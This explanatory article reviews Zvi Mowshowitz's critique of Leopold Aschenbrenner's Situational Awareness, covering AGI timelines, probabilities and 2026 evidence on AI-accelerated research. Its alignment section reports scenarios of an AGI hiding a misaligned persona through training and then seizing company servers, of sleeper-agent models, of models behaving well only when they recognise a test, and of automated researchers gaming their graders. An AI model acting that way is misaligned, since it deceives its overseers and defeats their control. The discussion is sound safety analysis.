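# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Leopold Model" and the debate over Situational Awareness

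## What the essay argues and how the post restates it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how he expected AI to change the world by 2030. He predicted that AI would soon do the work of AI researchers, that it would then speed up its own development until it far exceeded human ability, and that the US government would take charge along the way. Later that month Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in his newsletter, published a long critique, "The Leopold Model: Analysis and Reactions". He divides the essay into some forty claims, gives rough probabilities for most of them, and asks how much of the essay would still hold if parts of it were wrong.

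Aschenbrenner researched economic growth at Oxford before he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes that account. According to The Decoder, he says he shared a largely harmless document with three outside researchers and had earlier warned the company about gaps in its security.

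Mowshowitz's critique was the third of three posts. The first collected quotations from the essay, and the second, *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, discussed an interview of about four and a half hours with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the second post, Mowshowitz called Aschenbrenner "a worthy opponent" and thanked him for writing down what he actually believed, but also called him dangerously over-optimistic about whether people could keep control of advanced AI systems. Aschenbrenner then read a draft of the third post, and their exchange persuaded Mowshowitz that their views were closer than he had thought. The third post therefore sometimes gives Aschenbrenner's position as he explained it afterwards, which is milder in places than the essay sounds.

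### The argument of the essay

Aschenbrenner starts from trend lines. He says GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had roughly the abilities of a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, had those of a smart high-school student. He credits the jump to more computing power, more efficient algorithms, and "unhobbling", which means giving a model tools, time to reason and other ways to use abilities it already has. He multiplies the first two to get "effective compute", which he counts in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He expected about five more tenfold increases in the four years after GPT-4, and therefore another jump of the same size by the end of 2027.

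That jump would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Aschenbrenner means AI that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He pictures it as a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can take over a remote employee's job without the employer rebuilding its processes. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of AGIs and use them to improve AI itself, making a decade of progress in algorithms in about a year. This takeoff would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. He expected it before 2030.

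The rest of the essay is mostly about geopolitical power and electricity. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war, so whoever builds it first can set the terms for everyone else. Building it requires enormous data centers, perhaps one costing a trillion dollars, and the electricity to run them, and he wants both in the United States or allied democracies. It also requires secrecy, because anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers it has learned, has the model. He thought the leading labs could not stop China from stealing their weights.

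Aschenbrenner says that alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, is unsolved for systems smarter than people, but solvable. His hope depends on the length of the American lead. He writes that with a two-month lead, the United States would race through the takeoff with no room to slow down, while with a two-year lead it could spend part of that time on alignment. Mowshowitz restates this as the "margin of safety." Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on building rival systems.

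Aschenbrenner expected a government effort, which he calls The Project, to take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it need not mean outright nationalization. The labs would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He says that his main claim here is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that The Project is coming whether anyone likes it or not. But a few pages later he calls it the only sane option, which is a normative claim.

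Aschenbrenner contrasts his outlook, "AGI realism", with two camps he considers unserious: people who want to pause AI indefinitely and accelerationists who deny its dangers. He writes confidently, but he presents his story as the single most likely scenario for the decade and says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong.

### Five groups of claims and one test

Mowshowitz sorts Aschenbrenner's claims into five groups. He puts alignment second, after capabilities, whereas Aschenbrenner discusses data centers and security before alignment. To find out which groups the essay's conclusions depend on, Mowshowitz supposes that each group in turn is false while the rest of the essay is true, and works out what would follow.

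| Group | What Aschenbrenner claims | If this is false and the rest true |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The trends continue, AI reaches a researcher's level around 2027, and takeoff follows within a few years | Most of the argument lapses, including the case for The Project and a trillion-dollar cluster |
| Alignment | It is an engineering problem, which a few years' lead gives a very good chance of solving | By default someone builds superintelligence anyway, and people lose control of the future |
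| Power | Electricity is the coming bottleneck, and America must build the supply at home or with allies | China loses its most plausible advantage, and the American lead is safer |
| Security | The labs cannot keep secrets from hostile states without government help | Good news: the government can step in later, and the overall picture stays the same |
| National security | Superintelligence decides who prevails, China will compete for it, and no deal will hold without an overwhelming American lead | It depends which claim fails; several of them would change what America should do |

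The argument depends most on its claims about AI capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks that a date of 2029 instead of 2027 would change almost nothing. But if AI does not start accelerating its own development any time soon, there is no decisive lead to win and nothing for The Project to do. Some of the advice would still apply, because he thinks America should reform its permitting rules and build more power plants in any case, and that the labs' security falls short even against ordinary threats.

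If Aschenbrenner is wrong about capabilities, following his advice wastes a good deal of money, but if he is right about capabilities and wrong about alignment, it helps build an AI that goes out of control. Mowshowitz had already warned in the podcast post of "potential sign errors", meaning measures that are expected to help but do harm. He also describes a second way to fail, in which developers get AI to do what they ask and competition then pushes them to hand it one decision after another until people no longer run anything. If Aschenbrenner is wrong about alignment, the better outcomes require enough people to see that the problem is harder than they thought, and to stop. Mowshowitz notes that The Project might even help with that, since a small number of players could find it easier to reach an agreement and enforce it on everyone else.

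The plan is therefore useful only under narrow conditions. Extra time at the end, with AI researchers available to help, must make the difference between failure and success at alignment. If alignment is easy enough not to need that time, America will have raced for a large lead, and taken the other risks of racing, for nothing. If alignment is too hard to solve in that time, the lead will not save anyone. Whoever holds the lead must also be confident enough in it to use the extra time for alignment.

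In the national security group, Mowshowitz separates what countries should do from what they will do. If a Chinese victory would not be much worse than an American one, the case for racing weakens, but his prediction of how officials in Washington will behave stays the same, because they would not see it that way. If governments fail to notice what is happening until it is too late, The Project never starts, even if it was a good idea. The claim about deals matters most for policy, because the whole case for The Project assumes that no agreement is possible except from overwhelming strength. If an agreement is possible without it, the better course is to negotiate.

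In the rows on power and security, the test covers only the case where Aschenbrenner's diagnosis is wrong, say because the labs are already secure. It leaves out the case where the diagnosis is right and nobody acts on it, in which China copies the weights and the lead disappears, along with the margin of safety. Mowshowitz notes that Aschenbrenner's routes to victory all depend on fixing security, so the security premise can be essential to the plan even if it is unimportant to the picture of the world.

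### The argument readers may take away, and the one Aschenbrenner accepts

Mowshowitz worried that readers would come away believing that the race to superintelligence is all that matters and is inevitable, that "we" might lose it and have to win it, and that trying to win will not make all of humanity lose. They would then conclude that "we" should do everything in our power to win.

Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion mostly follows from the premises, but he rejects the argument because he disputes the premises, especially the fifth. He also objects to calling the race inevitable, since people who believe that will act in ways that make it true. He suspects that part of the trouble is decision theory, because much of the essay seems to him to rest on causal decision theory, which judges an act only by the effects it causes. On that view, each side may do better by racing, whatever the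 other side does. Mowshowitz prefers functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if deciding the output of a way of reasoning that others may share. Two rivals who know they reason alike then have a reason to cooperate that causal decision theory leaves out.

Aschenbrenner disowns the six-step argument too. Mowshowitz reports that his real position is closer to the following eight steps, given here with Mowshowitz's short answer to each:

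1. Superintelligence, how people build it and what they do with it, will be all that matters. *Yes.*
2. Superintelligence is inevitable. *Yes, on a longer time horizon, though people could plausibly slow it down.*
3. A close race between nations or labs almost certainly ends badly. *Yes.*
4. A rival getting there first would also be very bad. *Yes, but less so than Aschenbrenner thinks, provided the rival did not get everyone killed.*
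5. On the way there, weapons of mass destruction spread by default, and the world may descend into chaos. *Yes, though he worries about this somewhat less.*
6. The only way to avoid a race is to nationalize the effort, at least softly. *"I don't know. This is the question. Huge if true."*
7. With security of the standard the US government can provide, America can keep its lead. *Yes, or at least it needs to do far better than now. It does have a lead.*
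8. America can use that lead as a margin of safety during the transition, and to negotiate from strength. *He is not convinced, but admits that better plans are hard to find.*

Mowshowitz thus accepts most of the description, with reservations about degree, but does not endorse the two steps that turn it into a plan. The sixth step is also less clear than it looks, because the third refers to races both between nations and between labs. Merging the American labs would end the race among them, but it would not by itself end a race with China and might provoke one. To end the race with China, Aschenbrenner relies on a lead so large that the contest is no longer close, so the sixth step depends on the seventh.

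The essay gives some support to readers who took the six-step argument from it. One chapter is titled "The Free World Must Prevail", and the opening pages describe an all-out race with China as the lucky outcome. But the essay also contains the eight-step version, in the passages about using part of the lead to work on safety and about whether to delay a training run by three months when the alignment measurements look ambiguous. In both versions, America should get ahead and stay there, and the policies that follow for the next few years are much the same. The versions differ near the end, when someone has to decide whether to slow down.

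Mowshowitz traces his differences with Aschenbrenner to two main disagreements. The first is over how hard alignment is, and he thinks either man would change many of his conclusions if he adopted the other's view. The second is over whether any alternative to the race could work. Mowshowitz is far less pessimistic about that, even assuming Aschenbrenner is mostly right about the technology.

### The essay and its author's investment fund

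Some readers suspected a simpler, financial motive. When the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, with backing from Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The essay mentions that he had gone "all-in leveraged long Nvidia" in early 2023, meaning he had bet on the leading maker of AI chips with borrowed money or its equivalent. One commenter asked why anyone should listen to a man who publishes essays on how important something is while starting a fund to profit from it. The post quotes James Payor, who wrote that he did not trust Aschenbrenner to be honest about his intentions.

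Mowshowitz disagreed, though he allowed that he might be naive. He thought the essay set out what Aschenbrenner really expected and wanted. He said it was also rhetoric, in language chosen for national security readers, and that Aschenbrenner was raising money and so had reason to excite investors. The heavy talk of patriotism and the Constitution struck him as off, as did the level of confidence in several places. In another post he had reported that Aschenbrenner gave up OpenAI equity worth close to a million dollars because he refused to sign the company's exit documents. That is decent evidence that Aschenbrenner was not simply after money, though it does not rule out a bias towards forecasts that help a fund. Starting the fund is weak evidence either way about his sincerity, because someone who sincerely believed the forecast would probably have started one too.

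In the podcast post, Mowshowitz had raised a separate worry that the fund might make the situation worse, no matter how honest its founder was.

*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund, which shares the essay's name, opened in July 2024 and reached $45 billion in assets in July 2026. Later that month, chip stocks fell and the fund's lenders demanded more collateral. It had to sell all its leveraged stock holdings at a discount to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm, and was left with about $10 billion. A leveraged bet on chip stocks can fail in a month for reasons that have little to do with what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027.

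## Will AI do a researcher's work by 2027?

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that agreeing required only a belief in straight lines on a graph. He estimated that labs were increasing the computing power behind their best models by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of roughly 3.2, and that better algorithms added about the same again. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about ten every year. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, that comes close to the five tenfold increases he predicted, for which he gave a range of three to six. He also expected further gains from "unhobbling". He gave no yearly rate for these, but he expected them to make chatbots more like colleagues, able to use a computer and work on a project alone for weeks.

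Aschenbrenner's chart has two vertical axes. The left shows effective compute, which researchers can estimate from chips, spending and test results. The right gives human comparisons, from preschooler up to automated AI researcher. The forecast depends on both axes being right. Labs could deliver all five tenfold increases on time and still not have AGI if matching a researcher's abilities takes more effective compute than the chart shows.

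### Mowshowitz's estimates

Mowshowitz is much surer of the left axis than the right. He gives an 85% chance that the inputs and the direct measures of training, such as log loss (a score of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text), stay on trend until computing power hits physical limits. He gives only about a 50% chance that this turns into capabilities closely enough to the way Aschenbrenner claims for the rest of the scenario to follow. He calls this second estimate one of his most important numbers but holds it very lightly, because confident sources contradict each other and, in his words, "every answer sounds crazy."

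He is more confident about what would follow. If a drop-in remote worker could do AI research, he sees a 90% chance that a takeoff would transform the world within a few years. He also sees a 90% chance that bottlenecks other than electricity would not delay the takeoff for long.

Mowshowitz does not multiply these numbers together. The product is

0.85 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34

or about one chance in three that the whole chain holds. It would be a mistake to call this his forecast. His 50% has no 2027 deadline, so a world in which AI follows roughly the predicted path but reaches a researcher's level in 2031 would still count as a success. He also says that his probabilities are neither precise nor strongly held, and he warns readers that they will find inconsistencies if they look.

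For the 2027 date, Mowshowitz pointed to a market he had set up on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. In June 2024, bettors there put the chance of a drop-in worker by the end of 2027 at 33%. This is similar to the 34% figure only by coincidence, because the market covers just the worker's arrival. Including Mowshowitz's two steps for the takeoff, at 90% each, would lower the 33% to about 27%.

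The overall probability depends mostly on the step estimated at 50%. Lowering that estimate to 30% gives an overall probability of 21%, and raising it to 70% gives 48%. Raising any one of the other three estimates to 100% adds at most six percentage points.

Mowshowitz is more doubtful than Aschenbrenner about when AGI will arrive, but he thinks Aschenbrenner's forecast for the period after it is too slow. If nothing held back the artificial researchers, he thinks, the result would be closer to "a rather fascinating Tuesday" than to a takeoff lasting a few years. Aschenbrenner predicts years because he allows for many bottlenecks, such as the limited computing power available for experiments.

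The projection on the left axis also depends on someone building the computers. Mowshowitz gave a 90% chance to a $100 billion data center and a 40% chance to a $1 trillion one by 2030. He said he had not looked into the question much, and a Manifold market on the trillion-dollar cluster stood at 42%. He thought it 80% likely that electricity would soon become the limiting factor, and 90% likely that America had enough natural gas to supply the power if it chose to. He put the chance that private companies would fund the trillion-dollar cluster without government help at 30%, or 60% if that includes cases where only the difficulty of powering it stopped them.

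### The dispute over the right axis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, agreed that AGI by 2027 was plausible, but only because people knew too little to rule it out. He objected to the labels on the right of the graph, not to the straight line, because nobody knew how far up the left axis human-level research lay. It might be three tenfold increases above GPT-4, or nine, so this ignorance does not favor later dates. His point is therefore a stronger argument against Aschenbrenner's confidence in 2027 than against the possibility of it.

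Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, thought the graph's right axis assumed the conclusion. Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, meaning knowledge and practiced skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Shear thought GPT-4 had much more crystallized intelligence than a high-school student and much less fluid intelligence than a preschooler. If so, it can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, similarly objected that GPT-4 was far above a high-schooler in some ways and far below in others, and that averaging the two was not a rigorous method for a claim that so much depended on.

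Kerry Vaughan-Rowe, another critic, said that GPT-4 was very bad at reasoning and planning, and that this was why attempts to build agents on it had accomplished nothing. He thought reasonable people could disagree about whether more computing power would fix these weaknesses.

Aschenbrenner answered that he deals with this in the essay, and Mowshowitz accepts that Aschenbrenner is aware of it. Mowshowitz thinks the comparison with childhood is poor but the forecast could still turn out right. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger similarly did not dispute that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, but thought the argument for it was invalid.

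Tamay Besiroglu, whose research at Epoch AI had measured many of the trends that Aschenbrenner extended, was more supportive and called drop-in remote workers by 2027 very plausible. He had expected his probability to be substantially lower than Aschenbrenner's, but when they compared notes, they were not far apart. His endorsement counts most for the left axis, which he had been measuring.

The AI safety researcher known as Davidad thought Aschenbrenner's dashed line ignored a slowdown in the trend, or even reversed it. Using Epoch's estimates, he multiplied 4.1-fold annual growth in computing power by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency to get about 12-fold growth a year. His line reached AGI in the second quarter of 2028, and he joked about treating two quarters as a significant correction. His personal forecast was later, with the third quarter of 2029 most likely and a median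 in the second quarter of 2031. So even someone who accepted the graph's left axis could think 2027 was several years too early.

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argued that much of the economy would be slow to adopt drop-in AI workers, and he expected waves of bankruptcies among companies that adapted too late. Mowshowitz replied that this hardly matters to the forecast. Research speeds up as long as the AI labs and their suppliers use the workers, even if a grocery store refuses to use them to cut its costs. Manheim then clarified that he agreed about capabilities, but thought slow adoption would delay the moment when everyone else noticed. Mowshowitz's reply seems right about when research accelerates, and it implies that the evidence to look for is inside the labs.

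### How reviewers have graded the forecast

In *Situational Awareness: A One-Year Retrospective* (2025), Nathan Delisle examined Aschenbrenner's estimates one driver at a time, using public data up to June 2025, and found that they "mostly check out." He called the work inherently noisy and especially invited criticism of his sections on algorithms, unhobbling and hardware. His audit mostly supports the left axis, which Mowshowitz had already put at 85%.

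Two scorecards followed in 2026. Commenters disputed some of the grades in Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), from March. One thought that missing by less than a factor of two was not bad, particularly before the year's first quarter had ended, and the reply conceded that the rating was a bit harsh. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) graded eight major predictions against evidence from the middle of the year: three were on track, one was clearly wrong, two were open and two were too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open models would fade. The scorecard also listed in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes the grades easier to dispute.

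A tally like this is weak evidence about AGI because it gives each prediction equal weight, although most of the essay's argument depends on one. A forecast for the end of 2027 can also be on track in mid-2026 and still fail.

### AI researchers at work in late 2026

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October, AI agents used by its staff completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, compared with 23% in March. Success varied by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and OpenAI still described humans as central to the work.

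These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they expected to work. Longer tasks need more supervision, and agents that often need help during an ordinary working day are not yet drop-in workers. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finished successfully.

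Epoch AI came closer to a direct test by giving models its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. It attributes the more favorable results on ordinary benchmarks to test makers preferring tasks that are easy to grade and often comparing models with earlier models instead of people, and to developers sometimes training models to the test.

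Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on average than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. Shear and Vaughan-Rowe had complained of similar faults in GPT-4, a far less capable model. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so the gap is narrow on some tasks.

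### How much AI is speeding up AI research

On these tests alone, AI progress would look behind Aschenbrenner's schedule. The strongest evidence for his forecast comes from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. It spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, the developer of Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

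A doubling sounds modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why it implies a much larger change in the researchers' own work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning is easy to follow with Aschenbrenner's rates, in orders of magnitude a year:

- Before: 0.5 from computing power + 0.5 from algorithms = 1.
- After: 0.5 from computing power + 1.5 from algorithms = 2.

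If computing power keeps growing at its past rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and she assumes that experiments matter as much as labor. Under a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas), progress then grows with the square root of labor, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labor. Keeping up the faster pace takes still more, perhaps ten times the original amount, because the easy ideas are found first. She calls this estimate very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

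The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its dates after reading METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AIs and employ the best human team in the world. That is a stricter standard than Aschenbrenner's AGI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. Several methods led them there:

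| What the forecasters extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in "research taste", the judgment of which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up in labor that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| The share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on Epoch's capability index | July or December 2027 |
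| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The rows' agreement is weaker support than it looks because they rely heavily on recent data from one company. The group's dates also move a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. In August he still put even odds on a superhuman researcher before 2029. Even his version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. That is a reason to take METR's finding seriously without relying too much on the new dates.

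Much therefore depends on a single assessment, and outsiders can check only part of it. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Better measurement may not come soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

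The evidence fits Aschenbrenner's dates better than the order of events he predicted. He expected AI to match a researcher first and then to speed up research. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research a great deal while still failing Epoch's test of ordinary work. Critics of his graph's right-hand axis were right that AI's abilities would not advance together along a single scale. They were less right if they thought this would delay the acceleration, because an assistant that excels at some parts of the job can save a researcher most of the day.

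Mowshowitz has also moved towards the early dates. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's findings without regrading the essay, but describes the doubled pace as what "has been obviously happening." RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts its full form less than a year away, though the labs could stop or be stopped, the estimates could be wrong, or a bottleneck could appear. If it does happen that quickly, he expects it to go badly and probably to kill everyone.

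## Can alignment be solved with a few years' lead?

Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner is most wrong about alignment. He says they agree that everyone loses if developers push ahead without properly solving it, and that this will happen by default. Aschenbrenner thinks a large American lead would give developers a good chance of avoiding this. Mowshowitz thinks a lead would help, but that Aschenbrenner's plan would still fail too often.

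### Aschenbrenner's plan

In the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner says that controlling AI systems much smarter than people is an unsolved but solvable technical problem. When he wrote, developers steered their models mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model tries something, people rate the result, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. RLHF stops working once the raters can't judge the results. If a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code hides a security flaw.

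Aschenbrenner mainly wants alignment to provide side constraints, which are rules an AI must not break whatever its goal. He leaves which values to give an AI for separate discussion. His example is an AI that learns by trial and error to run a business and make money. Lying, fraud and hacking can make money, so training may well reinforce them. The developer needs a reliable way to add "don't lie" and "don't break the law", even when nobody can follow what the AI is doing.

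Aschenbrenner expects to solve alignment in two stages. In the first, people use several partial methods to align systems that are only somewhat smarter than they are. AI assistants can point human checkers to the suspicious line in a huge program. Honesty that a model learns on easy questions may carry over to hard ones. In experiments he worked on at OpenAI, a small model supervised a larger one, which closed part of the gap between them. He also hopes that researchers can build a kind of lie detector from a model's internal workings, and that early AGIs will still reason in readable English. In the second stage, millions of these AI systems work as alignment researchers and work out how to align their more capable successors. He wants extremely high confidence in the methods before each further tenfold increase.

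Aschenbrenner fears the speed of AI progress. In less than a year, developers could go from systems that RLHF can handle, whose mistakes do little harm, to systems that it can't handle, whose mistakes could be catastrophic. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he suggests that developers may have to stop for six months mid-takeoff, or move a large share of their computing power from capabilities to alignment. Only a country with a comfortable lead could risk doing either. He also wants isolated data centers and constant monitoring, so that an alignment failure wouldn't necessarily be catastrophic, though he expects a true superintelligence to get around almost any such defense. Given the stakes, he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan", but says it may be the only one available.

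### What Mowshowitz thinks the odds are

| Claim | Mowshowitz's estimate |
|---|---|
| Alignment is an ordinary engineering problem | 20% |
| Side constraints that people can understand are enough for superintelligence | 5% |
| More time and resources improve the chance of success | Over 99% |
| If anyone can find a solution, finding it takes time near the end | 60% |
| Developers solve alignment with several extra years, under fairly good conditions | 40% |
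| Developers solve it with little time and no answer in advance | 10% |
| Things turn out well once developers have fully solved alignment | 75% |

Mowshowitz's phrase "ordinary engineering problem" makes Aschenbrenner sound calmer than he does in his own chapter. Mowshowitz himself considers alignment an "impossible-level problem" that people must solve on the first try. His 20% allows for the possibility that he is philosophically confused and that alignment is an engineering problem, though still a very hard one.

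Mowshowitz's 5% figure for side constraints covers rules written in English for something much smarter than the people who wrote them. He excludes more complex constraints that another superintelligence might design. Aschenbrenner leaves the last part of the work to automated researchers, who might design such constraints, so his plan could succeed even if Mowshowitz's figure is right.

More depends on his estimates for time. Mowshowitz does not multiply them, but combining the chance of solving alignment with the 75% for what follows gives:

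- With several extra years: 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30
- With little time: 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075

A lead of several years thus makes a good outcome four times as likely, so Mowshowitz agrees that a lead helps. But the plan still fails about 70% of the time, even if America gets the lead and uses it. Mowshowitz writes that he would be thrilled with a plan 90% likely to work and would settle for substantially less. He also thinks that people may have to choose the least bad option, so whether 30% is enough depends on the alternatives.

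Both results are rough, since people Mowshowitz respects put the chance of solving alignment with a long lead anywhere from below 1% to very high. Rob Bensinger was pessimistic enough to call for an international halt. The 7.5% may also be too high, because Mowshowitz's 75% depends on people keeping the aligned systems contained while they decide what to do next, which would be hard in a close race.

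The remaining 25% covers the danger that competition leads people to hand control to AI systems that do what they are told. Mowshowitz expects this to happen unless someone prevents it, because the systems would be more efficient and competitive than people. Aschenbrenner also predicts part of this process, saying that armed forces will build AI into critical systems within a few years because those that refuse would be at their rivals' mercy. He predicts that promises to keep a human in the loop will not last.

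Mowshowitz's main reason for hope at this stage is that people could ask the aligned superintelligences for help. Even if things turn out well, he gives only a 5% to 50% chance that the result would look much like the liberal democracy Aschenbrenner wants to preserve, with votes on big questions and some form of rule of law.

### When a lead makes the difference

The plan pays off only if extra time at the end turns failure into success, and Mowshowitz's numbers give a rough idea of how narrow that window is. Suppose that developers could solve alignment in 40% of cases if they had several extra years, and that 60% of those solutions require time near the end. Then:

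- in 60% of cases, they fail even with the lead;
- in 16%, they succeed without it;
- in 24%, the lead decides the outcome.

Subtracting his 10% from his 40% gives a window of 30% instead. The mismatch arises partly because the 10% leaves out cases where someone finds the answer early.

The risks of racing, on the other hand, apply in every case. If America obtains a long lead and spends it on safety only half the time, the benefit falls from 24 percentage points to 12, or to 9 after the 75% step. A race that raised the chance of war or some other catastrophe by more than about 9 points would then do more harm than good. Mowshowitz gives no figure for those added risks, so his estimates do not settle whether racing is worthwhile, but they do show that a lead could be very useful and still not justify a race.

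Whoever holds the lead must also know when to use it. Mowshowitz thinks Aschenbrenner tacitly assumes they will. People may not recognize the last safe model before a dangerous one, and a developer can probably pause only once. If it pauses too early, it uses up the lead on models that may not yet show the problem. Aschenbrenner's chapter describes the same difficulty in a scenario where the automated researchers report that the alignment measurements look good, the humans don't fully trust them, and China has just stolen the weights.

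This problem has already come up on a small scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published that judgment in November, almost four months after the date it concerned, and a delay that long could take up most of the time available during a takeoff.

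### Can people trust the automated researchers?

The second stage of Aschenbrenner's plan depends on trusting AI systems to do alignment research. Richard Ngo, his former colleague at OpenAI, replied to the essay with a scenario in which that trust is misplaced. An AGI develops a second, misaligned persona during training, similar to "Sydney", the erratic and sometimes hostile character that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. The AGI is capable enough to hide this persona for the rest of training. The developer then has it write code inside the company, much like Aschenbrenner's drop-in AI researcher. Once it has access to the company's servers, it has many ways to gain control, and people may deploy it everywhere without realizing anything is wrong.

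Mowshowitz includes the scenario because Ngo wrote it in answer to Aschenbrenner, and does not present it as the strongest case for worry. But it challenges a central part of Aschenbrenner's plan, because RLHF can only discourage behavior that the raters see. Aschenbrenner knows this, and his chapter mentions early work on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted bad behavior that survived safety training. Ngo's scenario would also require the lie detectors and the monitoring of the model's readable reasoning to fail. Jules Robins, another commenter, doubted that methods like RLHF would keep working even until AGI. Robins pointed out that people receive similar reinforcement and often behave immorally when they think they can get away with it.

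Even if the automated researchers are honest, or at least nobody can show otherwise, someone still has to judge whether their solutions work. Aschenbrenner argues that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He might need months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good, though catching fraud might take longer. He concedes that this advantage has limits, because GPT-3 could not reliably catch a misbehaving GPT-4.

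Mowshowitz does not believe the rule holds in the cases that matter most for AGI. A useful evaluation has to give more than a yes or no, and the checker has to tailor it to the particular piece of work. He also points to an argument by Aaron Scher that the rule is false even for papers.

The rule clearly holds in some fields, such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that took years to find. But a proof comes with an exact statement of what it has to establish, and nobody has an equally exact statement of what makes a superintelligence safe. If developers reward an automated researcher whenever its graders like a proposal, it may learn to write proposals that only look good, even if it has no hidden persona. Aschenbrenner himself worries that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because it has fewer clear measurements. If so, automated researchers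 would speed up the dangerous capabilities work first, and the lead would have to be longer to compensate. There may also be no AI system both weak enough to trust and strong enough to solve the problem.

### Evidence from the models of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment in the company's models is low, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company admits that the relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognizes a test can behave well just for the test, as in Ngo's scenario.

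Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A review based only on a company's report can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but not evidence that the report leaves out. METR had far more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed a different section in November.

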